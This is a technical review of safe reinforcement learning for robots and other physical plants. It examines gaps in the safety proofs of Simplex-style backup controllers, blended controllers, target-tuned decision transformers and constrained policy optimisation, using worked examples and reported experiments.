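The proof does not cover every state in which the backup can take over, so it does not establish the claim of lifetime safety. The monitor acts when V is at or above ε, but the proof calculates the patch assuming that V is at most ε at that moment. If the plant moves in discrete steps, V can jump from below ε to well above it in a single step.

A small jump does no harm. With χ = 0.25 and η = 1.1, the theorem's test still holds if V is as high as 0.73 at takeover. Replacing the crude inequality in the proof with the triangle inequality raises this limit to about 0.93. But nothing in the design keeps the jump that small. The cap on the learned action and the inertia of a heavy plant both help, but the designer would have to prove that they suffice.

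For the one-dimensional plant they do not. With |x| ≤ 0.75 as the envelope, V = (x/0.75)². If the threshold ε is 0.65, the learner is still in control at x = 0.6, where V is 0.64. A full outward push then takes x to 0.87, where V is 1.35 and no backup can help. The threshold would have to be 0.44 or lower to be safe against every possible action.

Other Simplex designs instead switch controllers based on a prediction one step ahead. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* derives its switching rule from a barrier certificate for the backup, and adds a version for plants whose equations are known only to within an error bound. In real-time simulator tests with neural controllers for microgrids (small local power networks), the backup took over, on average, only a few control periods before an unsafe controller would have broken a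 limit. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) also switches based on a prediction.

Prediction closes the gap only if the model is accurate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. Before the robot drives, the method calculates, for each range of path curvature, which states each of several backup controllers can recover from. During the drive, the monitor predicts the state a proposed command will lead to and allows the command if at least one backup could recover from that state. Control returns once the robot is in a region where the backup is known to be stable, instead of after the fixed dwell time.

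In 4,000 simulated runs with exactly the model used for the proof, predicting one step of 0.05 seconds was enough to keep the robot from straying more than 0.98 metres, even though the group reversed the steering command for three seconds in each run. On the physical robot, with similar faults, one-step prediction let it stray as far as 11.4 metres. The largest deviation fell to 2.3 metres with five-step predictions, 1.1 with ten and 0.68 with fifteen. The proof assumes that the robot obeys speed and turning-rate commands at once, but a real robot's wheels slip and its motors take time to respond.

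Fifteen steps restored safety in every configuration, but the group found that number by trial and error and has no proof for it. In the final test, which used a twelve-step horizon, a neural network that had learned to drive by imitation stayed within 0.41 metres over three runs. The network did not learn during those runs, so the test shows that the monitor can protect a fixed policy but does not cover continual learning.

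### A target that the plant cannot hold

The SeC proof has a second gap. It needs the mismatch h to be zero at the target, but the stated assumption limits only how h changes between states. The backup's command F̂e is zero at the target, so the plant will stay there only if it would rest there without any command. A pole would stay at an upright target but fall from a leaning one.

On the one-dimensional plant, this is enough to make the theorem fail as written. In this example, the envelope is |x| ≤ 0.5, so V = 4x², and the model is exact. The backup takes over at x = 0.4, where V is 0.64, and aims halfway to the centre, at 0.2. Its command, −0.3e, should shrink the error by 10% per step. With η = 1.1, the patch test gives 0.34, so every condition holds. But the first command is only −0.06, and the tilt grows from 0.4 to 0.42. On the seventh step it passes 0.5 and leaves the envelope.

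Adding the constant command that holds the plant at the target would fix this example. But no such command exists for a leaning pole, because the cart would have to keep accelerating. Aiming at the centre of the envelope avoids the problem, and as calculated above, that target is safe for ε = 0.65 and η = 1.2 even though it fails the published test. A steady outside force, such as a slope or a constant wind, causes the same problem because it also leaves a mismatch at the target.

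The theorem also places no limit on the backup's command. On the one-dimensional plant, the invariant set ends at 0.75 only because of the motor's limit. A backup that commands more force than the motors can produce will not achieve the motion its proof assumes.

The experiments therefore support the claim for the tested conditions, but the theorem does not extend it to every stage of learning. This does not show that the robot was in danger. A backup can work well without a complete proof, and ten steps with χ = 0.25 may have been enough in practice.

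### When the solver finds nothing

The backup controller exists only if its matrix inequalities have a solution. A large κ leaves too little room for the error to shrink, and if κη reaches 1, no controller can satisfy the second condition. Raising η relaxes the first condition but tightens the second and the patch test. Cao and colleagues write that they chose their parameters to ensure a solution always exists, which may explain the value of 0.99 for the robot.

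The solver can fail even when the problem has a solution. The group found that a MATLAB-based solver gave more consistent results than the Python one, but they used the Python solver on the robot because exchanging data with MATLAB would have added delay. They do not say what the backup should do if the solver fails or returns late. The obvious choice is to reuse the previous answer, but its proof covers only the patch around an earlier state.

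Other designs avoid this dependence or plan for it. Jäger and colleagues do the slow calculation beforehand, which takes about 100 minutes for each backup controller. Their monitor then took 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds. They also describe an existing variant that checks a sequence of commands while the plant runs and uses the last sequence known to be safe if the check takes too long.

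The computer itself can fail too. Neural networks usually run on large general-purpose operating systems, where response times vary and a fault or an attack could disable the backup along with the learner. Nesti and colleagues put the network in one virtual machine and the sensors, monitor and backup in another on the same chip, separated by a small layer of software called a hypervisor. They ran this setup on a Furuta pendulum and a four-wheeled rover, where the backup handled unsafe behaviour by the neural components.

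### Unknown unknowns and the bound κ

Cao and colleagues say that their machine can learn to tolerate "unknown unknowns", or unforeseeable events. This is plausible for the learner, because if the floor turns slippery, the data change and the policy can adapt. But while it adapts, safety depends on the backup, whose proof requires the mismatch to stay within κ. Nobody can confirm beforehand that an unforeseeable event will keep the mismatch within a bound of 0.02.

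If the growth factor of the one-dimensional plant rises from 1.2 to 1.4, the error of 0.2 corresponds to a κ of 0.04, twice the assumed value. The backup may still keep the plant safe, because the proof allows for the worst case, but the guarantee no longer applies. The design does not measure the mismatch while the plant runs, so the monitor would not detect this.

In this design, the plant can stay safe throughout its lifetime even if the network is arbitrarily bad at its task, as long as the network cannot push the plant too far in one step. Safety also depends on the backup's model, motors and solver, none of which improves as the learner trains. This is a good tradeoff for a plant with well-understood mechanics, because engineers can test a simple backup thoroughly before learning begins.

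### Blending the two controllers

Abrupt takeovers can also hinder learning, because they hide the consequences of the network's actions just as a filter does. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, a group that includes Sha, propose to mix the two controllers instead. Their method, AutoSafe, sends the plant

a = (1 − λ) × learner's action + λ × backup's action.

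The weight λ is 0 deep inside the envelope and rises to 1 at its boundary. A parameter that the network learns sets how sharply it rises. λ also scales down the learner's random exploration near the boundary, where exploration is most dangerous. If the monitor detects an imminent violation, the backup still takes over completely.

The group compared AutoSafe with ordinary Simplex switching in four simulated tasks, using five random seeds for each. Simplex had a fixed backup controller, without the SeC-Learning Machine's patches. The table gives the average number of safety violations.

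| Task | Learner alone | Simplex switching | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 74.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Glucose control | 24.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 2,437.2 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Quadruped | 1,895.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Simplex switching prevented most violations on every system, but it was unreliable on the quadrotor, which has twelve state variables. The number of violations there varied widely between seeds. Jumps past the threshold and errors in the backup's model could both cause this. In a separate comparison, moving the threshold closer to the boundary led to more violations, which fits the explanation that the state jumps past the threshold.

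The difference in learning was even larger. On the quadrotor, the average return was 17.5 with switching and 740.8 with AutoSafe. A cart-pole experiment suggests why. The backup always steered the cart to the centre, while the learner had to bring it to a point 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre. With switching, the two controllers worked against each other at the farther points, and the share of time under the backup stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. With blending, the network's reliance on the backup kept falling.

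The SeC-Learning Machine largely avoids this conflict because its learner and backup have the same goal. In its cart-pole test, the reward consisted only of a term for staying near the target and a penalty on large learned actions. It is unclear whether correcting the memory would help or hinder a learner whose best policy differs greatly from the backup's.

Blending the two controllers' actions makes safety harder to prove. On the one-dimensional plant at x = 0.6, an equal mix of a full outward push and a full push back gives zero net push, and the tilt grows to 0.72. Jäger and colleagues warn that two controllers can cancel each other in this way, or settle the plant in a state where neither would settle it on its own. AutoSafe's formal assurance therefore comes from the backup controller's complete takeover at the boundary, which has the same gaps as any other Simplex switch.

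AutoSafe has also learned on a real cart-pole. In three runs, a Raspberry Pi controlled the plant 50 times a second while a workstation periodically sent it an updated policy. The plant stayed safe as performance improved and λ declined. The group notes that an inaccurate model can still limit exploration and performance, and that disturbances may require a backup that adapts while the plant runs. A successor to the SeC-Learning Machine takes up that problem for quadrupeds on changing ground.

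## A quadruped robot on changing ground: recomputing the backup as conditions change

A backup controller's reliability depends on the accuracy of the model used to design it. When a robot walks from a dry floor onto ice, the learner's policy and a backup designed for the dry floor may both fail at once. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) raises this objection to earlier schemes that put a fixed backup behind the learner. Those schemes assume that the backup always works, which is hard to defend when nobody can predict the ground.

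To handle changing conditions, the backup computes a new model, target and gains each time it takes over. The SeC-Learning Machine already did much of this, and two papers by overlapping groups developed it further. *Runtime Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2025) added limits on the backup's commands. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2025) connected the learner and backup to a camera-based navigation system. Real-DRL also moves the point at which the backup takes over and bases its proof on a different assumption about model mismatch.

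The most direct test of the objection was a simulation of a four-legged robot on rough ground strewn with stones. The backup could not keep the robot safe with a fixed model, but it could with a refreshed one, even when the robot was suddenly kicked. Mao and colleagues present this as a video comparison and do not report the number of trials.

### A zone for the learner and a patch for the backup

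Real-DRL lets the learner act only in an inner zone of the safe set, where every monitored quantity stays below a fraction η of its limit. The space between this zone and the limits gives the backup time to react. On the real robot, forward speed may differ from the commanded speed by up to 0.6 metres per second. With η = 0.6, the backup takes over when the difference reaches 0.36 metres per second.

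1. As in the SeC-Learning Machine, the backup recalculates the matrices A and B for the state at takeover and sets a target at χ times that state, with χ now between 0 and 1. With χ = 0.3, the target is a speed difference of 0.11.
2. It defines a patch around the target that extends a fraction θ of each limit to either side. With θ = 0.5, the patch runs from −0.19 to 0.41.
3. A solver looks for gains F such that the command Fe, where e is the offset from the target, keeps the plant in the patch without exceeding the limits on commands.
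4. The backup keeps control until the plant is back in the learner's zone.

The quadruped's model treats the robot as a single rigid body and assumes that the controller can command its accelerations directly. Only the entries that describe how the body is tilted and turned change with the state, so only a small part of the model is refreshed. The model includes neither friction nor the weight of a load on the robot's back. Recomputing the backup therefore adapts it more to the robot's posture than to the ground. The backup responds to the tilt that a slope causes, but the calculation accounts for ice only as model mismatch.

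### What Theorem 5.2 requires

Under the backup, the offset from the target obeys

next e = (A + BF)e + h(e),

where h(e) is again everything the model misses. The error measure is again E(e) = eᵀPe. The main assumption is that E(h(e)) ≤ κ for every offset in the patch. Since the states with E < 1 form an ellipsoid inside the patch, κ = 0.07 means that the mismatch can move the plant by at most about √0.07, or 26%, of the ellipsoid's radius in one step.

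The solver's matrix inequalities place the ellipsoid inside the patch, make it large enough to contain the state at takeover, and keep every command within its limits. They also make the modelled error shrink:

(1 + φ) × E((A + BF)e) < α × E(e) for every nonzero e,

where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1 and φ above 0. Finally, the chosen numbers must satisfy what the paper labels condition (22):

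η < θ + χη < 1 and (1 + φ)κ / ((1 − α)φ) < (1 − χ)²η²/θ².

If all this holds, Theorem 5.2 guarantees that the plant stays in the safe set while the backup is in control, that the commands stay within their limits, and that the plant returns to the learner's zone after a finite number of steps.

The left half of condition (22) is about geometry. It places the takeover state inside the patch and the patch inside the safe set. The right half comes from a bound on the error at each step:

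E(next e) < α × E(e) + (1 + 1/φ)κ.

Repeated steps bring E down towards (1 + 1/φ)κ/(1 − α), where the mismatch adds as much error as the backup removes. The plant is sure to be back in the learner's zone once E falls to (1 − χ)²η²/θ², so this level must be low enough for E to reach that value.

With η = 0.6, χ = 0.3, θ = 0.5, α = 0.8 and φ = 1, θ + χη = 0.68, which lies between 0.6 and 1. The right half becomes 10κ < 0.49 × 0.36/0.25 = 0.7056, so κ must stay below about 0.0706. Under the bound, the plant returns to the learner's zone within 4 steps if κ = 0.05, but can take up to 18 steps if κ = 0.07, or 0.6 seconds at the robot's 30 decisions per second. If κ = 0.08, the plant still cannot leave the patch, but it may never return to the learner's zone, which would leave the backup in control permanently. Once κ exceeds 0.1, the bound no longer guarantees that the plant stays in the patch.

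### Two gaps closed and one left open

The proof for the SeC-Learning Machine does not hold when the plant cannot rest at the backup's target. In the previous section's example, the backup took over at x = 0.4 and aimed at 0.2 with the command −0.3e, but the plant still drifted past its limit of 0.5. The tilt at the target grows by 0.04 per step, while the backup removes a tenth of the offset each step, so the plant would settle 0.4 away from its target, at x = 0.6.

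Real-DRL's assumption limits the mismatch itself, not only how it changes between states, so this steady growth of 0.04 counts toward the limit κ. A design meets condition (22) only if the plant would settle within 0.2 of the target, and this one fails for every choice of θ. With χ = 0.1, the target is 0.04 and the plant would settle within 0.08 of it, well inside the 0.36 that the condition allows, so the backup works. The limits on commands also close a gap in the earlier proof, which allowed the backup to command more force than the motors could produce.

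The remaining gap is that the theorem assumes the backup takes over exactly at the edge of the learner's zone, but a plant that moves in discrete steps usually lands beyond it. A small overshoot only reduces the margin. In the worked example, if the plant lands at 0.7 of a limit instead of 0.6, the largest permitted κ falls from about 0.07 to 0.06. Past 0.71, the takeover state lies outside the patch, and nothing in the design keeps the learner from jumping that far. Mao and colleagues suggest a trigger that predicts unsafe states, but leave it to later work.

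The solver's delay makes the jump larger. On the one-dimensional plant with its original limits at ±1, the motor can recover from |x| up to 0.75, so the learner's zone must end at 0.5 to withstand one full outward push. If the learner's push continues for one more step while the solver computes, the zone must end at 0.29.

Mao and colleagues wrote a faster solver in C and timed it on the matrix problem from their simulated terrain. It took 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer, 36 on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin (a computer made for robots) and 150 on a Raspberry Pi 4. The robot receives a new command every 33 milliseconds, so on the two smaller computers the solver takes longer than the time between commands. The buffer zone is meant to allow for such delays, but the paper gives no rule for calculating η from them.

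### Settings that do not fit the theorem

Mao and colleagues write that their settings satisfy condition (22), but the values they print for the real robot do not. With η = 0.6, χ = 0.3 and θ = 0.3, the sum θ + χη is 0.48, which is less than η. The backup takes over at a distance of 0.42 from its target, as a fraction of the limit, while its patch extends only 0.3, so the robot would start outside the region the proof covers. Elsewhere in the same appendix, η is 0.3. That value puts the robot inside the patch but would require κ to be below 0.0064, and the paper sets κ to 0.01. The settings for the simulated quadruped fail in the same way as the first set, while those for the cart-pole pass.

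The matrix inequalities are even stricter. One makes the ellipsoid contain the takeover state and includes a safety factor that grows with n, the number of state variables. Another keeps the ellipsoid inside the patch. When a limit on a single variable triggers the takeover, both can hold only if √n × η < θ. For the cart-pole, which has four state variables, that would require 1.4 < 0.5. None of the printed settings meets this requirement, and neither does the worked example above, which illustrates only condition (22).

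The theorem looks repairable, because the proof only requires the ellipsoid to contain the offset at takeover. Written as an inequality, that requirement would be (1 − χ)η < θ, which is already the left half of condition (22). None of this shows that the robots were in danger, since a controller can work well even when the conditions of its proof do not hold. The experiments are evidence about the controllers as built, but they do not test the theorem.

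### Two memories and a sampling rule

Real-DRL keeps the learner's experience and the backup's interventions in separate memories. As in the SeC-Learning Machine, the backup's records serve as examples of how to recover near a limit.

The reason for separating them is that dangerous states are rare. If the learner drew training examples at random from one large memory, it would seldom see them. Real-DRL therefore decides how many examples to take from the backup's memory according to the plant's present state. It uses a safety indicator V(s), which is 0 at the target and reaches 1 at the edge of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the safe set. In a batch of L examples, the number from the backup's memory is

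L × (ρ₁V + ρ₂), rounded up and capped at L,

where the designer chooses ρ₁ and ρ₂. With a batch of 5, ρ₁ = 1, ρ₂ = 0 and V = 0.5, the formula gives 2.5, so three examples come from the backup's interventions and two from the learner's own experience. At V = 1, all five come from the backup.

Both experiments used batches of 512 examples, with settings far from this smooth mixture. On the simulated terrain, ρ₁ was 0.01 and ρ₂ was 0.05, so the backup's share stayed close to a fixed 5 or 6%, rising only from 26 examples at V = 0 to 31 at V = 1. For the cart-pole, ρ₁ was 10 and ρ₂ was 0.1, which is close to a switch. The share started at 52 examples, and the backup's memory supplied the whole batch once V reached 0.09.

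Mao and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated cart-pole that spent 90% of its learning time in ordinary conditions and 10% in a difficult environment. They then switched off the backup and ran the learner in the difficult environment from five starting states. A learner trained with the rule stayed within the limits much more reliably than one trained from a single memory. In another comparison, learners that could use the backup's experience improved faster and more steadily than those trained only on their own. Both groups had the same total memory, 200,000 records, so the advantage did not come from storing more data.

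### Kicks and dropped loads on a real robot

The hardware tests used a Unitree A1, with the same training and walking speeds as in the SeC-Learning Machine's tests. The safety limits covered only forward speed and body height, not body tilt. Height had to stay within 12 centimetres of its target.

Mao and colleagues exposed the robot to disturbances that had never occurred in its training:

- random disturbances of the learner's commands, combined with a load of about 1.8 kilograms dropped onto the robot's back
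- the same random disturbances, combined with a kick and a fault that delayed or blocked communication on the robot
- the same random disturbances, combined with a sudden push from the side.

They report that the robot stayed safe in all three cases, and show this in a video, but do not say how many times they ran each test. Three successes in independent trials, one per combination, would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63%. Cao and colleagues report the same three combinations on the same type of robot, and also do not give the number of trials.

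The random disturbances are meant to represent "unknown unknowns". Each is drawn from a distribution whose shape changes at random from step to step but whose range is fixed. They act on the learner's commands, so they test whether the backup takes over in time, but not how well it copes when its own commands are disturbed. The dropped load, the kick and the push are harder tests because they act on the robot whichever controller is in charge.

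These physical disturbances probably exceed what the theorem covers. With κ = 0.01 and θ = 0.3, the assumption allows the mismatch to change the robot's forward speed by at most 0.018 metres per second in one control step, an unmodelled acceleration of about 0.5 metres per second squared. The backup may command up to 10 metres per second squared. A kick hard enough to make the robot stumble almost certainly exceeds the allowed mismatch. The theorem doesn't cover the communication fault either, because Cao and colleagues state that their proof assumes working computers, sensors and mechanical parts. The robot's recovery is a good sign for the design, but the proof does not guarantee it.

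### Ice in a simulator

To test changing ground, Mao and colleagues simulated the Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, in NVIDIA's Isaac Gym. The robot had to pass four waypoints on terrain that changed from flat to uneven, with trees, large rocks, movable stones and unexpected patches of ice. The learner started from scratch, and the researchers compared the controllers after 4,500 training episodes. In the table, CLF-DRL is a learner whose reward is based on a Lyapunov function.

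| Controller | Outcome | Waypoints | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL | Fell | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | Hit an obstacle | 1 | – | – |
| Runtime assurance | Fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | Hit an obstacle | 2 | – | – |
| Real-DRL's backup alone | Finished | 4 | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | Finished | 4 | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

The refreshed backup finished the course safely without any learning. Adding the learner cut the completion time by 18% and energy use by 19%. Average power was almost the same in both cases, so the energy saving came from the shorter trip.

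The paper does not report how many runs each row represents, and a similar table in the earlier study by Cai and colleagues suggests that results can vary. That study also used a simulated Go2, four waypoints and 4,500 episodes, but does not mention ice. In its test, Phy-DRL passed all four waypoints in 56.6 seconds without falling or hitting an obstacle, although the table does not count the run as a success. In the Real-DRL test, Phy-DRL hit an obstacle after one waypoint. Ice, chance or a difference in training may explain the different outcomes, and a single result from each test is not enough to tell which.

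In the same study, Cai and colleagues defined the safe set by limits on forward speed and body height, so a robot could stay within it and still walk into a tree. They left obstacle avoidance to the navigation system and the learner's reward, and the theorem does not guarantee it. Their own system hit an obstacle after 1,500 episodes. It finished in 48.6 seconds after 3,000 episodes and in 45.4 seconds after 4,500.

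### How often the backup has to step in

If learning works, the backup should take over less and less. Mao and colleagues measured the share of each episode that the backup spent controlling the simulated cart-pole, over 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each. After episode 50, the backup rarely took over. The team also switched the backup off in episodes 5 and 50 to test the learner alone. In episode 5, the learner already kept the cart and pole within their limits from five starting states, and by episode 50 it also brought them much closer to the target.

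After only 15 episodes in the cart-pole test of the *Runtime Learning Machine*, the learner rarely needed the backup. That learner had already trained in a simulator, while Real-DRL's learner started from scratch, which may explain the difference. Cao and colleagues repeated their measurement with five random seeds and three episode lengths.

A falling takeover rate shows that the learner has become competent in the conditions it has met, but it is a poor guide to the first minutes on new ground. The backup's memory barely grows when the backup rarely acts. If the ground then changes, most of the stored recovery examples come from the old ground, and the sampling rule relies on them most when the plant is close to its limits. New interventions would gradually add better examples, but until then safety depends on the backup.

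The *Runtime Learning Machine* defines lifetime safety as the plant staying in the safe set from any starting state in that set. Even with a perfect learner, this is impossible on the one-dimensional plant, because no controller can keep the plant in the set if it starts at x = 0.8. Real-DRL instead requires the plant to start in the learner's zone, a condition engineers can meet.

### When the mismatch exceeds its bound

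Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about mismatch cannot always hold, for example during natural disasters and snow squalls. They therefore add a monitor that compares the measured state at each step with the state the model predicted from the previous one, and uses the difference as an estimate of h. If E(h) exceeds κ, the backup adds a compensating command whose effect on the plant matches the difference as closely as the motors allow.

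This improves on the SeC-Learning Machine, which could not detect when its guarantee no longer held. But taken literally, the published formula has the wrong sign. Suppose a wind adds 0.05 to x at every step on the one-dimensional plant. The measured x is then 0.05 higher than predicted, so the formula gives a compensating command of +0.05. The next state is then 0.10 above the prediction, whereas a command of −0.05 would have cancelled the wind. This is probably an error in the write-up, since the stated aim is to reduce the mismatch.

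With the sign corrected, the method works well against a steady disturbance and poorly against a sudden one. It uses the last step's mismatch to predict the next, so a kick is over before the compensation begins. The error left after compensation is the change in mismatch from one step to the next. A proof for the compensated backup would need to bound that change and show that the extra command stays within the motors' limits, but the paper does neither.

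Compensation also cannot replace lost strength. If the motor of the one-dimensional plant delivers only half the commanded push, the largest push falls to 0.075 and the invariant set ends at 0.375. A learner's zone that ends at 0.5 then contains states from which no command can keep the plant safe. Ice similarly limits how hard a walking robot's feet can push against the ground, and commanding more acceleration may only make the feet slip further. The safe response would be to shrink the learner's zone, but η is fixed in advance.

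Part of the guarantee can survive a violation. The bound on the error still holds at each step if the actual value of E(h), here called m, replaces κ:

E(next e) < α × E(e) + (1 + 1/φ)m.

With α = 0.8 and φ = 1, a plant at E = 0.3 stays in the patch as long as m is at most 0.38, more than five times the limit of 0.07. At E = 0.9, m can be at most 0.14. If the plant is still in the patch when the mismatch falls below κ again, the theorem applies again from that state. A brief violation may therefore be harmless near the target but end the guarantee just after takeover.

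The monitor cannot distinguish these cases in advance, because it can measure the mismatch only after the plant has moved. It also checks only the states that the plant visits, while the theorem needs the bound to hold throughout the patch, so the monitor can show that the assumption has failed but cannot confirm that it holds. Its test uses the matrix P, which the solver computes at takeover, so the monitor does not check the ground while the learner is in control.

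## Policies restricted before and during deployment

For many plants, nobody has a model good enough for designing a backup controller. The alternative is to restrict the learner to policies that already meet a safety constraint. Nothing then corrects a bad action during a run, so safety depends on how the learner chooses its next policy.

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS). PLS trains a policy on recorded data without running it on the plant, then adjusts only two numbers on the live system.

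### Two numbers instead of a whole network

The policy is a constrained decision transformer, a neural network that predicts the next action from the history of the episode. It also takes two targets as inputs, one for the episode's total reward and one for its total cost. In training, these inputs hold the totals that each recorded episode reached, so the network learns which actions tend to go with which totals. On the plant, an engineer sets both targets at the start, and after each step the controller subtracts that step's reward and cost from them.

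The totals often miss their targets. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had a cost target of 20 but incurred about 45. In other tasks, the policy was more cautious than necessary. PLS therefore tunes the two targets by measuring their effects.

A safe search is practical because PLS tunes only two numbers, the targets, rather than the network's weights. Judging by its published dimensions, the network has roughly 600,000 weights, far more than the three or so adjustable numbers that the grid-based optimisers tested on quadrotors can handle. Two targets with 100 values each give only 10,000 settings. PLS searches these settings much as SafeOpt does, with one Gaussian process for reward and another for cost.

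1. The engineers supply at least one setting that they know meets the cost budget b.
2. PLS runs the policy at one accepted setting for a batch of episodes (20 in the experiments) and averages the results.
3. It accepts a new setting if u + L × distance ≤ b. Here u is the upper edge of the cost band at a setting it has already accepted, and L is a limit on slope, as in LoSBO.
4. It keeps testing the most uncertain settings that might enlarge the accepted set. When these tests have little left to reveal, it looks for the highest reward within the set.

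The neural network's weights never change during this search, and the final setting stays in place for long-term operation.

### What the guarantee assumes

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, the expected cost stays within the budget at every setting PLS tries. The band extends α standard deviations to either side of the prediction, where

α = √(2 ln(|Z| j²π²/(6Δ))),

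|Z| is the number of settings and j is the round. With 10,000 settings and Δ = 0.05, α is 5.0 in the first round and 6.6 in the hundredth, far above the constant of 2 in the quadrotor experiment. Because α grows with j, the chance of any failure stays below Δ however many rounds there are.

Where SafeOpt needs a norm bound that its users cannot check, PLS assumes that the true cost function is a random draw from the Gaussian process the designer chose, and that the measurement noise is Gaussian. Wachi and colleagues support this with a second theorem, which shows that the gap between targets and actual totals behaves like a draw from some Gaussian process, plus a bias. But the theorem does not guarantee that the designer's kernel is the right one, and they set the kernels by hand in the experiments.

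The bias may also be large. One part of its bound is H²√(ε/2), where H is the number of steps in an episode and ε measures how imperfectly the network can imitate the recorded behaviour. With 200 steps, this part stays below one unit of cost only if ε is below about 1.25 × 10⁻⁹. The second theorem therefore makes a Gaussian process a reasonable model, but does not prove that its error bands are correct.

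The theory also assumes that the recorded episodes are independent and come from a single fixed policy, on a plant that responds almost deterministically. The episodes must include outcomes close to the targets the engineer wants to set. Another part of the bias bound is inversely proportional to how densely the data cover those outcomes, so halving the coverage doubles that part. If a plant's records contain only slow, cautious operation, the engineer has no basis for requesting fast operation at low cost.

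Training on records is harmless, but the guarantee does not cover collecting them. It also requires the first setting to be safe, which the group considers easy to arrange by choosing low targets. However, the robot with a target of 20 incurred a cost of 45, so a low target does not ensure a low cost, and engineers need separate evidence that their first setting is safe.

### Results against six other methods

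The experiments used nine simulated locomotion tasks and six other methods that learn from recorded data. The table summarises the results for a budget of 20, averaged over five runs per task. It shows costs as multiples of the budget and scales rewards so that 0 is the worst recorded episode and 1 is the best.

| Method | Tasks over budget | Highest average cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
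| BCQ-Lag | 8 of 9 | 27.00 | 0.78 |
| BEAR-Lag | 6 of 9 | 12.35 | 0.38 |
| CPQ | 1 of 9 | 3.06 | 0.00 |
| COptiDICE | 5 of 9 | 6.60 | 0.45 |
| CCAC | 5 of 9 | 7.62 | 0.56 |
| Decision transformer, fixed targets | 2 of 9 | 2.23 | 0.72 |
| PLS | 0 of 9 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The comparison with fixed targets is the most informative because both methods use the same kind of network with the same configuration. On the task where fixed targets produced a cost of 2.23 times the budget, tuning the targets reduced the cost to 0.77 times the budget and lowered the reward only from 0.47 to 0.41. On a hopping robot that had been too cautious, tuning raised the reward from 0.68 to 0.83 and kept the cost within the budget. PLS also met a budget of 40 on all nine tasks.

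These figures describe the final settings, but a few settings tried during the search exceeded the budget. The group attributes this to the guarantee being probabilistic and to the difficulty of building an accurate Gaussian process. The group also set L to 0, and the acceptance rule as written would then admit every setting as soon as one was safe. The program presumably checked each setting's own error band instead, which would preserve the guarantee if the bands were valid.

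PLS finds nearly the best targets for its network, but Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a nearly optimal policy. If the recorded data contain no good way to do the task, tuning the two targets will not produce one.

### CPO: a budget on every update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) lets the whole network change but restricts each update. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from the current policy πₖ and choose the next policy π to

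maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to J(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

J(πₖ) is the current policy's expected discounted cost and d is the budget. A(s, a) is how much more reward action a yields in state s than the current policy yields there on average, and A_C is the same quantity for cost. D measures how differently the two policies choose actions. The limit δ defines a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one that its data is informative about them.

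The averages use states that the current policy visits, because the learner has no data from the next one. A new policy reaches new states, so it can exceed the budget even if CPO solves this problem exactly. The excess is at most

√(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. To reduce it to 1, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never exceeds the budget, but they rejected it for practical use because its steps would be too small.

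Solving even the approximate problem takes too much computation for a large network, so CPO replaces the cost with a straight-line estimate. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number θ, its expected cost is 10θ², and the budget is 20. At θ = 1 the cost is 10 and its slope is 20, so the straight line reaches the budget at θ = 1.5, where the real cost is 22.5. If CPO estimates the slope from a limited sample of episodes and gets 16 instead of 20, it may go as far as θ = 1.625, where the cost is 26.4.

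Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) checks each proposed update and shortens it if necessary, but this check relies on the same sampled estimates used to compute the update. When the policy exceeds the constraint limit and no allowed update would bring it back within the limit, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing the violation. The original experiments also added a safety margin by counting the estimated probability of soon entering an unsafe state toward the limit.

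In simulations with a moving point, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, CPO kept the cost close to its limit. The main alternative was a primal-dual method, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ after the policy exceeds the limit. On the four-legged robot, this method kept the cost roughly within the limit for about 350 updates. The robot then learned to run, and the cost jumped because the penalty was no longer large enough.

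Later work tries to shorten this delay or redesign the trust region. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) strengthens the penalty as soon as a policy exceeds its budget, by an amount that depends on how steeply the cost changes. The extra term is zero while the policy is within budget, so it speeds up recovery but doesn't prevent the first violation. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) changes the measure of distance between policies so that, in theory, each trust region contains only safe policies. In experiments, its practical algorithm reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

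### RL-SGF: staying safe at every iterate

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, want the learner to have a safe policy whenever someone stops it. Their algorithm, RL-SGF (reinforcement learning-based safe gradient flow), picks the change Δθ in the policy's parameters that will

minimise g₀ · Δθ + ‖Δθ‖²/(2h)

subject to αhV + g · Δθ + ‖Δθ‖²/(2h) ≤ 0.

V is the expected cost minus the budget, so it is negative for a safe policy. The gradient of V is g, and the gradient g₀ points in the direction where expected reward falls fastest. The designer chooses α and h, with αh below 1.

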